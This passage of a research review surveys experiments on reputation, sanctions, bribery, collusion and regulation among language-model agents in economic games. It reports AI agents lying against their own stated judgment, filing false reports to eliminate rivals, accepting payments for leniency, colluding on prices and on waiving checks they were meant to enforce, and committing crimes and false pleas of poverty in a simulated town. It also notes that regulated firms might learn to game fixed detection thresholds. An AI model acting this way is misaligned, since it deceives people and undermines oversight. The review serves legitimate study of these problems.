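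GPT-4o also excuses about one in five refusals to help a good recipient, which directly benefits defectors. In a population of 22% discriminators and 78% unconditional helpers, all with good reputations, everyone earns 4. Under simple standing, a newcomer who never helps gets help only from the unconditional helpers and earns 3.9. Under GPT-4o's norm, discriminators sometimes help the newcomer too, so it earns 4.1 and defection spreads. The share of discriminators needed to keep defectors out rises from 20% to 25%, or from 50% to 62% if b is only twice c. Pires and colleagues found that GPT-4o's norm supported little cooperation despite being so close to simple standing, which they attribute to this leniency.

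Applying the same payoffs to all 21 models is a stricter test than matching each model to its closest textbook norm. In a population of discriminators, who help good recipients and refuse bad ones, only the judgments of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 make both choices worthwhile. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash narrowly fail the test. These results help to explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 supported high cooperation in the simulations although they followed no recognisable norm.

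### Asking for better judgments

Pires and colleagues also added one of four instructions to the prompts of four models. In one, they told the models that their opinions could affect whether people helped in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four models moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 0.620 to 0.869, and its approval of refusing them fell from 0.699 to 0.443. With the payoffs above, donors would then do better to help defectors, so the instruction removed the incentive to refuse them, on which cooperation depends. The instruction might still be useful where opinions are private, since norms close to image scoring work best there.

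Other instructions had less predictable effects. When the researchers asked Phi-4 to consider what it would have done in the donor's place, its approval of refusing to help bad recipients rose from 0.529 to 0.844, enough to make justified refusal worthwhile. The same request made Llama 3.1 8B harsher. When they asked it to imagine everyone judging as it did, its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 84.7% of cases to 1.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed under any instruction. An operator who wants a particular norm would therefore need to measure the verdicts a prompt produces. Stating the norm outright, which none of these instructions did, might work better.

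### Judging people in groups

In a group, a player may face good and bad partners at once. Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule to find which norms sustain cooperation in a three-player public goods game. Cooperation was stable under 656 combinations when the game doubled contributions, and under 128 when it multiplied them by 1.1.

Those 128 norms all follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player must contribute if both partners are good, and loses its good reputation if it doesn't. If exactly one partner is bad, a good player withholds its contribution and keeps its good reputation. The norms differ in how they treat other cases, such as when both partners are bad. Those cases matter less because a free rider entering a cooperative population is usually the only bad player in its group.

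Suppose the game doubles each contribution of 1 and divides the total equally among three players. If two good players contribute and the third free rides, each good player earns a third of a unit and the free rider earns four thirds. If both good players withhold, everyone earns nothing. Withholding therefore removes the free rider's profit, but each good player also loses what it would have gained from the other's contribution.

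Even a norm that follows the principle can fail to restore good reputations when too many players have bad ones. Under 12 of the 128 norms, players with bad reputations can redeem themselves only in groups with enough good players, or can hardly redeem themselves at all. If good players become too rare, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation. Wei and colleagues suggest giving players a fair second chance and limiting false accusations.

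They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a player's action was acceptable, given the reputations of all three players. They called the actions X and Y to avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect", and repeated each question 50 times. With only the basic facts, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the partners' reputations. Two further prompts added background. One described what the leading eight norms have in common, and the other explained that withholding can deter free riding. With either prompt, the models approved of withholding more often, especially when both partners had bad reputations. When only one partner did, the models still approved in only a minority of cases.

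Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving, because judges who condemn withholding protect free riders from the only sanction in the game. The prompt's wording may have influenced these judgements. It described contributing as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden", which sounds admirable, and it used the word "acceptable", which is a different standard from deserving a good reputation. It is also morally reasonable to disapprove of an act that harms an innocent partner. But in the theory, whether or not withholding is fair, penalising it gives players less reason to do it, so free riders can spread.

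### From verdicts to conduct

A model that judges well as an observer may act differently when helping lowers its own payoff. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that people have such a gap too.

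*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares what a model judges to be right with what it does in the same situation. In one scenario, a hospital will get a bonus that saves Dana's job if Dana reports a shorter average waiting time than the true one. The small model OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. When the prompt put the model in Dana's position, it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 runs.

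In 19% of the scenarios that tempted it, OLMo-3 usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the researcher removed the incentive. Llama 3.1 8B also had a gap, but Qwen 2.5 7B had none that the test could detect. Tulu 3 showed no gap although it started from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference came from later training. Pires and colleagues tested both Llama and Qwen, and these results suggest that Qwen's verdicts may predict its conduct better than Llama's do, although the temptation scenarios did not involve reputations.

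Models treat partners differently according to reputation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner described beforehand as cooperative, competitive or unknown. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5% with those of bad reputation. The partner's actual behaviour mattered far more. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with partners who played a generous strategy and 17.7% with those who played an exploitative one. Because each model played the same partner repeatedly, most of this was direct reciprocity. The reputation label supposedly came from a questionnaire, so the models didn't have to judge any past act.

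Language models may refuse to help defectors yet disapprove when others do the same. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, agents usually defected against partners who had just defected. Yet most of the models that Pires and colleagues tested often disapproved of such refusals. If a population combined the two tendencies, agents who refused defectors would get bad reputations, and others would refuse them in turn. In theory, reputations collapse this way among image scorers. The two studies used mostly different models and games, so whether one model does both is still untested. An experimenter could ask a model to judge an encounter as an observer, then put it in the donor's place, and later have it meet someone who had made a justified refusal.

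### Artificial agents among people

Pires and colleagues treated the language model as an adviser that everyone consults. In the model of Pires and Santos, an artificial agent plays the game itself, and whether it eases the punishment dilemma depends on its strategy. A discriminating agent, which helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, raises cooperation among people. An agent that helps everyone reduces cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, because defectors also benefit from its help. Under simple standing, people cooperate at high rates even when only a small share of interactions are with a discriminating agent. Under stern judging and shunning, people barely cooperate until that share passes a threshold, and then almost all of them do.

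The agent works partly by giving people a common reference point. In the main version of the model, people judge it only by whether it helps, so their opinions of it do not depend on what they think of the recipient. If most of them consider the agent good, they will also agree that someone who refuses to help it has behaved badly. When people applied stern judging to the agent, as they did to each other, it no longer reduced their disagreements. But agreement was not the main factor, since disagreement increased along with cooperation under shunning. This happened because without the agent people had mostly agreed that everyone was bad.

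The result requires strong assumptions besides the fixed strategy and shared opinions of the agent's copies: all copies make the same mistakes, every interaction has observers, and people gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. People must also be willing to accept the agent. In an earlier model with public reputations, summarised in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025), a fixed negative view of artificial agents undermined their benefit. At the time, Pires was still developing studies with real participants.

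When people met the agent often enough, most of them began helping everyone and left the agent to refuse defectors. This is also a risk, because few people would still refuse defectors if the agent's operator withdrew it or changed its strategy.

### Whether one model means one opinion

Agents built on the same language model might come close to public assessment without a central institution, because copies of one model start with the same tendencies. In Swakman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, some people excused justified refusals and others did not. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), people gave matching answers 14% of the time when they had no reason to coordinate, while answers from the same model matched significantly more often. However, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns against comparing one model's consistency across two runs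 with agreement between two different people.

Agents that share a norm can also disagree, because a single misread act can make their opinions diverge, as in Ann's case. Agents on the same model have different memories, see different encounters and read different descriptions of them. GPT-4o approved of refusing a bad recipient in 68.5% of cases. If two copies read such different descriptions that their verdicts were independent, they would agree only 57% of the time. Two descriptions of the same encounter would share some details, so actual agreement should be higher, and copies that read identical text should nearly always agree. A shared record of encounters may therefore increase agreement more than a shared model does.

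Discussion can make agents' opinions more alike, but not necessarily lead them to the right verdict. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups of 25 agents discussed contested topics for ten rounds, with each group running on one small model. In 98 of 108 comparisons, their opinions ended up less diverse than those of the same agents working alone. Their opinions also became more extreme, and in 53 runs every agent that held a view ended on the same side.

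A mistake that all agents share, such as one made by a public institution, does less harm than a private mistake, unless it is predictable. If a model judged certain names more harshly, the same agents would be at a disadvantage in every encounter. A defector could also learn which descriptions of a refusal GPT-4o excuses. It would then keep its good reputation after far more than the average of one in five refusals, and the same excuse would work on every copy of the model.

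Populations that mix people and different language models lose part of the advantage of a common judge. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises evidence that different language models give similar answers to open-ended questions, but the models differ in how they judge those who deal with defectors. GPT-4o approved of helping a bad recipient 99.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 26.5% of the time, so they would disagree about roughly 73% of such acts even if both had perfect information. They would then disagree about whether to help the donor and how to judge anyone who refused. People would add their own norms. Pires and colleagues assumed that everyone consults the same model and left populations with several models to future work. It is therefore still unknown whether people and agents built on different language models would come to share opinions of one another, or how much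 disagreement their cooperation could survive.

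## Experiments with punishment and other enforcement

Some experiments let agents or institutions impose fines, pay to punish, guarantee that a trade goes through or expel offenders, as well as refuse help. Most of these experiments use public goods games or markets, where a contribution benefits the whole group or the same partners meet repeatedly. They show whether enforcement works, but they test indirect reciprocity only to the extent that third parties act on an agent's reputation.

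### Choosing to play under sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between joining a group with sanctions and joining one without. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The payoffs and the costs of rewarding and punishing were the same as in the original experiment. Agents got new identifiers every round, so none of them could build a personal reputation.

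The table shows averages over all rounds, except that the share of people choosing sanctions is for the final rounds.

| Players | Contribution (out of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
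| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four chat models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Agents running on o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of decisions, while the chat models never gave that little. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike people, who punished more often.

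High contributions did not always make agents better off. GPT-4o agents earned 48.1 tokens each, close to the 48.2 their contributions would have earned them without punishment. Agents running on o3-mini at high effort would have earned 47.5 without punishment but earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. They must have lost the other 10.5 tokens to punishment. The o3-mini result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview.

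The experiment does not show how much of the cooperation was due to sanctions, because agents could always choose the group that had them. The prompts also gave the agents no goal, so a model that contributed a lot may simply have been inclined to cooperate. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Tewolde and colleagues' later results suggest that chat models no longer cooperate much more than reasoning models when nothing rewards cooperation.

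### Punishment that falls on the wrong agents

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared a public goods game with and without a punishment stage, a comparison that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues lacked. Groups of four agents played ten rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the punishment version, after contributing, an agent could anonymously pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

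| Players | Final contribution with punishment | Without punishment | Effect of punishment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 15.2 | 3.0 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.53 | 9.78 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 10.79 | 12.99 | −2.20 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 9.12 | 11.45 | −2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 13.59 | 15.56 | −1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 10.29 | 12.47 | −2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 7.50 | 8.01 | −0.51 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. The contrast with people is partly due to how people and models behave without punishment. People's contributions collapse without it, so punishment can prevent a large decline. The models' contributions stayed level or rose over the rounds, and the 7B agents gave about as much without punishment as people gave with it.

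At 1.5B, 7B and 14B, the agents also punished high contributors more than low ones. An agent gains by contributing only if low contributors receive more punishment. The 1.5B and 14B agents already punished high contributors more in the first round, before any agent could have had a grievance. Only the 32B agents clearly punished low contributors more.

People who punish cooperators are often free riders taking revenge for having been punished. Teo found almost no sign of this among the agents. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. But the program recorded zero punishment when it couldn't read a reply, which would hide some retaliation if there was any.

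Teo then changed only the name of the sanction, calling it a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". No name consistently produced the highest contributions, and Teo concludes that the sanction reduced cooperation because of its economic cost rather than its name. But with the 14B model, final contributions ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 depending on the name, with "points" lowest and "punishment" highest. This gap was wider than the gap between games with and without the sanction. With the 7B model, final contributions reached 16.03 when the sanction was called a "fee", slightly more than without a sanction. The finding that punishment never helped therefore depends on the main comparison calling the sanction a "deduction".

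### Preventing defection or punishing it afterwards

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight arrangements in a simulated market. The 18 agents all ran on DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximise their own utility. Each could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed, so it had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own in return. Each agent traded with seven to nine neighbours and could send private and public messages.

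The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen began adding agents that always defected, bringing their total to 4, then 8, then 16. The table shows the average utility of honest agents, summed over rounds.

| Arrangement | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no defectors added | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mediation | A neutral program executes trades that both sides delegate to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
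| Partner choice | Agents see public scores and can cut or request links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Messages, with no formal arrangement | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Both sides sign, and a breach costs 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
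| Complaints | Victims pay 1 to bring a case | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can pay 1 to remove 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to second-order free riding, in which each agent preferred to leave punishment to others. This explains why sanctions did not help, but not why agents earned 43% less than with communication only. If nobody had punished anyone, they should have done about as well in both conditions. They must have either spent utility punishing each other or traded less profitably. Defectors did not cause the gap in earnings, because it was already 129 in the first 50 rounds and was 123 in the last 50.

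By contrast, mediation's lead over communication alone grew from 41 to 124 as defectors arrived. When both sides delegated a trade, neither could defect, so an honest agent did not need to know whether it could trust its partner. Delegating was free and took a single action. Agents delegated 57.8% of trades, and Ng and Shen report no defections in the rest. They suggest that the option to delegate discouraged defection even when agents did not use it.

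Under the complaints system, victims paid a fee of 1 to file a complaint. A successful complaint brought 3 in compensation, for a net gain of 2, while an unsuccessful one brought a fine of 2, for a total loss of 3. Filing was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeded 60%. An adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades, so honest victims should usually have won, but Ng and Shen report that defectors rarely faced a case.

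Contracts did worse than communication only, although they had been the best arrangement in CoopEval. In that benchmark, one agreement could cover the whole group and payments were automatic, whereas agents in the market had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal. They rejected or ignored 1,448 of 4,817 proposals and breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication only. The number of trades does not explain the whole ranking, though, because mediation produced the highest utility with 8,330 trades, fewer than communication only.

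### What the public score added

In every condition, agents saw a lifetime summary of their dealings with each partner and the details of their last five rounds, and they could warn others in public. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a central score to a market that already had direct reciprocity and gossip, so the low total for the public reputation score does not show that reputation was useless.

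The score also fell slowly when a newcomer defected. Every agent started at 1. After each trade, its new score was 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the trade had succeeded or 0 if the agent had defected. An agent that defected in its first six trades would still have scored 0.53, although others could also see its trade counts. Scores seemed more useful when agents could also choose their neighbours, which fits Ren and colleagues' results with RepuNet.

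Ng and Shen ran each condition once, with one model. Another of their tests suggests that single runs may be unreliable. They kept the mediator but replaced the simple defectors with language-model agents instructed to undermine the market, and tried six versions of the instructions. The most damaging version, which spread distrust between honest partners and wasted their time with bad offers, reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%. The first version increased it by 14.0%. Ng and Shen think those ineffective saboteurs served as extra trading partners, but the increase may also have been chance. If chance can cause differences that large, the 9% gap between communication only and the public score could be chance too, though the 43% loss under costly sanctions is harder to attribute to it.

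### Giving reporters a reputation

Enforcement by reports relies on agents that have seen an offence, but they may lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) addresses this by giving each agent a reputation as a reporter, based on whether its accusations have proved true, not on whether it has helped anyone.

Ye and Steinhardt had agents compete in three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Published rules prohibited conduct such as deceptive advertising, and agents could report one another for breaking them. If the program removed an agent, it earned nothing for the rest of the game. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers trained some of the bad agents on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. They instructed others to win aggressively, and some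 of those instructions suggested abusing the reporting system.

At first, the program removed every agent that anyone reported. Bad agents used false reports to get rid of competitors. When the bad agents were the specially trained models, the program removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, the same models mostly made accurate reports, because a fishing agent gains most from the removal of agents that overfish. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, guilty or not. A personal stake in enforcement overcomes the reluctance that Ng and Shen saw, but it may also give agents a reason to lie.

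Ye and Steinhardt's solution starts with a reliability score for each reporter:

reliability = (2 + confirmed reports)/(3 + confirmed reports + false reports).

Each agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the program adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score. Once the score reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the accused agent's recent actions. The program removes the agent if the check finds a violation, then updates the reliability of everyone who reported it. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a history of false reports needs others to report the same target or has to report it repeatedly.

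An agent could still mix true and false reports to keep some influence. A second version therefore makes each false report count more than the one before. The first false report adds k to the formula's count of false reports, the second adds 2k and the third adds 3k. The table compares the two versions for k = 3 and an agent with no confirmed reports.

| False reports | Reliability, simple version | Confirmed reports needed to regain 2/3 | Reliability, escalating version | Confirmed reports needed to regain 2/3 |
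|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

A good agent can recover from one honest mistake if it reports accurately afterward, but an agent that has lied three times can hardly recover in a game of 15 rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt tested five removal rules against four kinds of bad agent in each of the three settings. They scored each rule by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the rest. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

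| Removal rule | Worst score in 12 tests | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove everyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove false reporters too | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weigh reports by reliability | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Weigh by reliability, with escalating penalties | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The escalating version, which reduces a false reporter's influence but never removes it from the game, came first or second in 11 of the 12 tests. Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that lied constantly, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model of costly punishment, harsher penalties likewise do more harm to agents with mistaken labels.

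These results depend on the checker. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model so that checks would take little compute, and they did not test agents that tried to deceive it. Their agents also could not help one another, so the experiment did not test indirect reciprocity. Still, weighting each gossip message by its author's record might make gossip safer by reducing the influence of colluding agents like those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. This has not been tested, and gossip about a private exchange would be hard to check without an independent record of the exchange.

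### Leaders who accept payments

A central enforcer removes the need for agents to report or punish one another, but it can have interests of its own. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) ran 4,320 games based on a bribery experiment that Muthukrishna and colleagues designed for people. Groups of five agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with one agent in each group as leader throughout. Each agent received 10 points per round, which it could keep, contribute or offer to others. The leader decided separately whether to accept payments and whether to fine members. Each group ran entirely on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

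Baltaji and Varshney told every agent to maximise its own payoff. They also told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings, and others to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. The table shows average fines on GPT-5.6 Luna members that contributed nothing, when the group could not see past payments or fines.

| Leader's goal | Free rider offered no payment | Free rider offered a payment |
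|---|---:|---:|
| Own payoff | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own payoff and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Under all three goals, offering a payment reduced the average fine by about 70% to 80%. The rules did not require this leniency, since leaders could accept a payment and still impose the full fine.

Contributing all 10 points left a member 7, 5 or 3 points worse off, depending on how much the game returned for each point. By a rough calculation that assumes full contributors are not fined, an average fine of 7.7 points is enough to make contributing worthwhile in all three cases, but a fine of 1.8 is not enough in any of them. Leaders who also cared about the group imposed average fines too low to deter even free riders who contributed nothing. Their groups still earned more than they would have without contributions, so some agents must have contributed for other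 reasons.

Claude members rarely offered payments, and when they did, their leaders generally did not fine them less. But Claude leaders' fines often took more points from the group than the resulting cooperation added. Fined points disappear, as in other forms of costly punishment.

### When disclosure makes matters worse

Baltaji and Varshney also replaced one member with an agent that offered the leader 1 point per round and never contributed. Only some groups saw a full history of contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's decisions on those offers, and fines. The table shows the group's earnings per round before and after the replacement.

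| Model and leader's goal | Without disclosure | Change | With disclosure | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own payoff | 84.7 → 72.2 | −14.8% | 78.5 → 61.2 | −22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own payoff and group | 79.7 → 66.7 | −16.3% | 78.5 → 58.5 | −25.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 91.8 → 74.7 | −18.6% | 90.0 → 72.1 | −19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own payoff | 73.7 → 60.7 | −17.6% | 76.5 → 58.0 | −24.1% |
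| Claude Haiku 5.5, own payoff and group | 72.4 → 60.2 | −16.9% | 73.0 → 56.5 | −22.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 63.2 → 61.5 | −2.6% | 69.0 → 56.2 | −18.4% |

Disclosure increased the loss in all six comparisons, though only slightly for GPT-5.6 Luna leaders who put the group first. The percentages understate the damage because five players who contribute nothing and pay no fines earn 50 points. With disclosure, Claude groups fell to 56–58 points, which left little of the gain from cooperation.

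Any group earns less when a free rider replaces a contributor. Baltaji and Varshney estimated this direct loss and subtracted it. In GPT-5.6 Luna groups, the remaining loss was 2.3% to 9.0% of earnings without disclosure and 10.9% to 16.5% with it. Most of the additional damage therefore came from how the other agents reacted.

Members who saw a free rider escape punishment could not fine it, exclude it or replace the leader. They could contribute less, but this hurt cooperative members as much as the free rider. In GPT-5.6 Luna groups, members also learned from disclosure that payments bought leniency, and they began offering far more. Claude members contributed less after seeing the free rider, even when the leader fined it.

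In the donation game, by contrast, the agent that sees a partner's record also decides whether to help. It can refuse a known defector without hurting anyone else, and refusing saves it the cost of helping. In the bribery game, only the leader could punish, and the leader could earn more by not punishing. Members could have sent points to good contributors, but the recipient gained only one point for each point sent. This makes b equal to c, so even perfect discrimination between good and bad agents could not satisfy (g − h)b > c, and reputation could not have made helping profitable.

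Disclosure may work better when agents can use what they learn against the enforcer. Baltaji and Varshney cite *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, in which agents elected their leaders and full disclosure of the group's results held leaders to their promises. In the bribery game without the planted free rider, disclosure raised earnings by 9.1% in Claude groups whose leader put the group first, lowered them by 7.3% in GPT-5.6 Luna groups with a self-interested leader, and made no clear difference in the other four cases. Agents saw contributions, payments and fines together, so the experiment can't show which information was responsible when disclosure did harm. Publishing the leader's decisions without each member's contribution might have had a different effect.

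### Enforcement that sustains collusion and bad norms

Even an honest and effective enforcer can support the wrong behaviour. Horiguchi and colleagues' agents sometimes punished those who had punished cheats. According to the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), human communities have used the same sanctions that sustain cooperation to enforce food taboos, clothing customs and some harmful practices.

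Members of a cartel cooperate to keep prices high, which harms outsiders. Each member could gain by undercutting the others, so the cartel lasts only if they punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether language-model sellers punish such cuts. They copied a running market with two sellers, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the other seller's behaviour in the copy and the original.

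Of nine language-model sellers with no special training for the game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. For every unit its rival cut, it lowered its own price by 1.01 units, while a seller interested only in its current profit would have lowered its price by 0.37. But pairs of GPT-5.2 agents reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models often set high prices because they followed fixed rules that ignored the market, not because any seller was enforcing those prices.

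Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They trained some against a rival that copied the model's last price and others against a rival that repeatedly undercut it. Each trained model then played against a copy of itself, and pairs with either kind of training could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In pairs trained against the copying rival, when one seller cut its price, the other did not respond, so the cut was profitable. In pairs trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller could match the cut in full, but this made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Profits alone are therefore not enough to tell whether anyone is enforcing a cartel, just as the number of helpful acts is not enough to tell whether donors discriminate. Because the two sellers met in every period, their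 punishment was direct reciprocity.

Records of past dealings can also keep collusion going. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that were supposed to check each other's work jointly waived a rule they could not satisfy, and continued after the incentive to do so had gone. Erasing their memories ended the collusion in all three models tested, but it continued in eight of nine cases when only part of the memory was removed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists loss of access to shared memory as a possible sanction, along with lower scores, fewer communication channels and exclusion from the network. Shared memory also holds the reputations that useful cooperation depends on, so removing access to it could end that cooperation as well as the collusion.

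### A public regulator against cartels

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, proposed a regulator that makes collusion unprofitable. In their simulated market, two firms repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Earlier work had found that language-model firms tend to divide such a market, with each firm dominating one good. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. They ran 90 games without rules, 90 in which the prompt prohibited collusion, and 90 with the regulator.

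The regulator is a fixed program that publishes its rules and records every decision in a permanent log. It monitors public data on production and market shares. If it detects signs of collusion, it warns the firm, then fines it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspends the firm for several rounds. Firms can return to good standing if the market becomes competitive again.

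A self-interested firm should stop colluding when the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a sanction, S is the loss it causes and Δπ is the gain from collusion per round. If collusion adds 10 units of profit and the chance of a sanction is 25%, the sanction must cost the firm at least 40 units. If detection takes several rounds, the sanction must also cancel the profit from those rounds. The condition resembles qb > c, with the sanction in place of the lost help.

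| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Regulator | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with it than without it. The regulator reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. It intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of punishment alone did not produce the reduction. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment with people, by contrast, punishment became rare once players had learned to contribute.

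Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues judged collusion by the same two things the regulator penalised: how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the market was. Firms could therefore have learned to avoid these signs while still limiting competition in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that fall.

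The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on an economic model by Joseph Harrington in which a higher chance of detection, or damages set at a higher multiple of the harm, lowers the price that a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not. A fixed fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges, so it gives an existing cartel no reason to lower its price. Fines that take a share of profit, like those in *Institutional AI*, at least grow with the firms' earnings.

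This regulator is a program with no payoff of its own, so it cannot gain from leniency as the leaders in the bribery game could. Ng and Shen adapted it to punish defection in their market, where it raised honest agents' utility 7% above the level with communication alone and spread the gains more evenly than mediation did. But someone has to choose the thresholds and supply accurate data. The firms in *Institutional AI* saw 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, which could help cartel members notice when one of them cheats. A platform might weaken a cartel further by reporting each firm's decisions to the regulator but not to other firms, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test this.

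## Simulated towns and agents in real use

In most of the experiments described so far, an agent chooses between two or three actions in a short game. Agents in real use can do much more and may run for months. Simulated towns resemble these conditions more closely, and since early 2026 researchers have also been able to study public networks on which agents post, offer services and rate one another.

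### Ten agents in a town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent had more than 120 tools, including tools for talking, voting and sending credits to others. Its memory included labels for how much it trusted its neighbours. Agents that ran out of energy died. The town's constitution prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Agents could report crimes at a police station. Nobody acted on the reports, but the town could remove an agent if 70% of voters agreed.

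Akkil and colleagues ran four towns, each on a different model, and a fifth on a mixture of all four. All five towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions. The table combines their results with crime counts from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary by Emergence AI, which built the platform. The last column counts messages in which agents asked for credits while falsely claiming to have none left.

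| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | False claims of having no credits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
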